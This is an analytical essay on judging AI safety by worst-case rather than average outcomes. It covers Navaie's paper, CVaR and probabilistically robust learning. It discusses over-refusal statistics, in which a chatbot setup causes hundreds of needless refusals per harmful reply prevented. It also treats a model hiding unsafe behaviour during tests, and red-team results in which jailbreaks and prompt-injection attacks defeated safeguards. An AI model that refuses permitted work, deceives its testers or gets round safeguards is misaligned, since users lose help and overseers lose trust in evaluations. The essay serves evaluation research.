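Navaie argues that safety research should limit worst-case outcomes instead of optimising averages, partly because some harms are irreversible. A success rate of 99.9% might be excellent in most of AI, but the remaining 0.1% could include a catastrophe. In an average, later gains can make up for earlier losses, but there are no later gains if a loss ends the activity. A company with a 1% chance of ruin each year has a 63% chance of ruin within a century, however profitable its average year is.

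Rare, severe losses also make averages hard to estimate. Suppose one case in 1,000 costs $1 million and the others cost nothing. The mean is $1,000 per case, but 90% of samples of 100 cases contain no loss and give an estimate of zero. An accurate estimate requires knowing how often the rare case occurs in deployment, which nobody knows for a new technology.

Opponents add to the problem because they search for the rare case. Navaie counts the model itself as a possible opponent, since it may hide unsafe behaviour during a test, and writes that an apparent pass may be evidence of deception. That would be true only if a deceptive model were more likely to pass than a safe one, and even then the evidence could be weak. If a deceptive model passes 99.9% of the time and a safe one 99%, a pass raises a 1% suspicion of deception to just 1.01%. It is more defensible to conclude that when a deceptive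 model can easily pass a test, a pass is weak evidence for or against deception.

The set of possibilities behind a worst case can be as arbitrary as the distribution behind an average. Suppose the largest loss in a set is 10, and somebody thinks of another possibility with a loss of 1,000 and a frequency of one in a million. Adding it multiplies the maximum by 100 but raises the mean by only about 0.001. Supporters of worst-case claims can reply that a stated set is open to criticism, whereas a test set's weights often go unnoticed. They can also point out that the one-in-a-million frequency is a guess, and a useless one if an attacker can cause the new possibility at will.

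Nearly every system fails on some input, so a worst-case test without limits would give almost all models the same result. Navaie concedes that no finite set of tests can fully assure the safety of a general-purpose system. The paper compares its proposed standards to those for clinical trials, which can't cover every patient but still make claims about treatments easier to check and contest.

Another reply is to limit the attacker. Anthropic wrote that it didn't expect Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards to be perfectly robust, but did expect them to hold up for several days of continuous attack by top experts. Tests can refute this claim, and weaker safeguards would fail it. But it leaves open what "hold up" means:

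- AISI got answers to single questions within a few hours.
- Trajectory Labs exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser using Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards, after five days of adapting an approach it had developed on an earlier version of them.
- Trajectory Labs spent about five days on another method without finding a universal jailbreak.

If one answer counts as a failure, the safeguards didn't hold up. If a failure requires completing one serious task, the result is borderline. If it requires a universal jailbreak, the safeguards held up in these tests.

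The objection I find hardest to answer is left out of many safety scores: a maximum over harms ignores probability and benefit.

A crisis chatbot can avoid giving harmful advice by refusing every message, but then it helps no one. Without standing instructions, Fable 5.1 gave harmful responses to 5.33% of harmful requests in Anthropic's tests, compared with 0.47% on claude.ai. Its refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects rose from 0% without those instructions to 0.34% on claude.ai.

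Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and all the others resemble the harmless test requests. In a million requests, the website's setup would prevent about five harmful responses and cause about 3,400 needless refusals, or about 700 for each harmful response prevented. Most real requests are less sensitive than the test requests, so the true number of refusals would probably be lower. Seven hundred needless refusals are a small harm compared with helping someone build a weapon, but a large one compared with telling a rude joke. Supporters of worst-case claims can count a needless refusal as a loss too, but then someone has to decide how many refusals are as bad as one harmful response.

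The case for worst-case claims is strongest when an opponent chooses the conditions or a single failure would do unacceptable harm, and weakest when conditions vary by chance and harm adds up over many failures. Even Navaie asks only for stricter evidence as possible failures become more severe and harder to reverse, not for a pure worst-case rule. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also combines several kinds of claim about misalignment (roughly, a model acting against its developers' intentions). It argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that unknown, severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely, and it assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately.

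### Robustness to most changes

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, propose a criterion between the average and the worst case. They work with image classifiers, which may recognise a photo but fail after a tiny change to its pixels. Let x be an image with the correct label y, h the classifier, and δ a change from an allowed set Δ. Three ways to score the classifier are

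- average: E over (x, y) of [mean over δ of the loss on x + δ]
- worst case: E over (x, y) of [maximum over δ in Δ of the loss on x + δ]
- most changes: E over (x, y) of [the smallest u such that the loss on x + δ exceeds u with probability at most ρ].

All three scores average over images, so even the worst-case score takes a maximum only over the changes to each image. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, the third score is the share of images that the classifier mislabels under more than a fraction ρ of the changes.

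The same idea applies to rewordings of a request. Suppose testers try 1,000 rewordings of each of three harmful requests, and the model responds harmfully to 0, 5 and 30 of them, respectively.

| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| Average over all rewordings | 1.2% of responses are harmful |
| Robust to at least 99% of rewordings (ρ = 1%) | One of three requests fails |
| Robust to every rewording | Two of three requests fail |

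Robey and colleagues argue that training against the worst change to an image overcompensates for rare events and lowers accuracy on ordinary ones. Their method allows a small share of changes to cause errors. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos, it beat the alternatives by six percentage points when the test required robustness to 99% of changes.

This criterion suits random disturbances, such as noise in a camera, but it fails against an attacker. The request with five bad rewordings passes at ρ = 1%, yet someone who tries rewordings at random has an even chance of finding a bad one within about 140 tries. The criterion can also be too lenient when a deployed model receives many random inputs. If a million users each send one random rewording of that request, about 5,000 of them get a harmful response.

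Like any quantile, u doesn't depend on how bad the exempted cases are. The criterion also needs a probability distribution over changes. A uniform distribution is an obvious choice for changes to pixels, but there is no obvious equivalent for changes to sentences.

A soft maximum avoids the sharp cut-off at ρ. It is (1/t) × ln(mean of e^(tL)), where L is the loss and a larger t gives the largest losses more weight. For the ten conversation losses from the start, which have a mean of 10 and a maximum of 70, it gives 12.6 at t = 0.01, 47.1 at t = 0.1 and 67.7 at t = 1. Robey and colleagues object that t has no clear relation to robustness, which makes t hard to choose.

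The fraction in CVaR is easier to interpret because CVaR is a worst case over distributions, for example over every deployment mix in which no case is more than five times as common as in the test.

1. To make the mean loss as high as possible, an opponent raises the frequency of the worst case to five times its test value, then does the same for the next worst, until the frequencies add up to 1.
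2. With ten equally common cases, each can rise from 10% to 50%, so the two worst cases take up the whole distribution.
3. The mean loss is then the average of the two worst losses, which is the CVaR for the worst 20%.

CVaR for the worst fraction α is the highest possible mean when no case becomes more than 1/α times as common. A shop that expects no customer question to become more than five times as common can therefore use CVaR for the worst 20%. An attacker who knows a phrasing that appears in one in a billion requests can make it a billion times as common in their own requests, so CVaR for the worst 5% does not bound the mean for those requests.

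### Rewriting a published claim

In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported that adding prompt injection probes reduced the model's overall attack success rate in coding environments to 2.05%. These probes inspect the results of an agent's tool calls for planted instructions before the model acts on them. The testing company Gray Swan ran 200 attacks in each of 40 scenarios. If Y(s, j) is 1 when attack j succeeds in scenario s and 0 otherwise, the published rate is

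(1/40) Σₛ (1/200) Σⱼ Y(s, j) = 2.05%.

The figure treats the axes as follows.

| Axis | Treatment in the 2.05% |
|---|---|
| Request and environment | Mean over 40 scenarios |
| Attempt | Mean over 200 attacks per scenario |
| User | Fixed: one automated attacker, which trained on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models |
| Training run | Fixed: the final Fable 5.1, with older models answering some requests |
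| Episode | One attack, with no stated period of use |

If an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success, the mean over attacks should become a maximum:

(1/40) Σₛ maxⱼ Y(s, j) = 18/40 = 45%.

Anthropic gives the 18 of 40 in the same table as the 2.05%. It also reports that, with the probes on, a stronger attacker with longer and more varied training succeeded in 12.80% of attempts and in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

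The published attack success rate for Fable 5.1 is also an average over two models, because an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers any request that a safety filter flags. In the first attacker's run without probes, Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses, and 9.77% of the attacks on it succeeded. No attacks succeeded among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but those requests may have been easier to handle because the filter hadn't flagged them. The published rate therefore describes the whole product, including the filter and both models, much better than it describes Fable 5.1 alone.

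A version of the claim that a reader could check might be:

Gray Swan tested Claude Fable 5.1 in 40 coding scenarios with thinking and prompt injection probes turned on. Older models answered the requests that safety filters flagged. An automated attacker that had trained on these scenarios against earlier Claude models made 200 attempts in each scenario. It succeeded at least once in 18 scenarios and in 2.05% of all attempts. A stronger attacker succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios and in 12.80% of all attempts. These results do not estimate how often attacks succeed in ordinary use.

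Anthropic describes the stronger attacker as a stress test under highly permissive conditions. A company whose agent reads public web pages might still plan for the 36-of-40 result, while one whose agent reads only its own staff's code has better reason to use the rate per attempt. Neither company should apply the figures to Anthropic's newer Fable 5.2.

An outside tester with access to the scenarios and the attackers could repeat the test and compare the counts. Such checks may be rare in safety research. In a pilot count of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that four reported worst-case or adversarial results and none cited an independent check of its main claim. One person coded the papers, and the sample is so small that the 95% interval for the share with an independent check runs from 0% to 28%.
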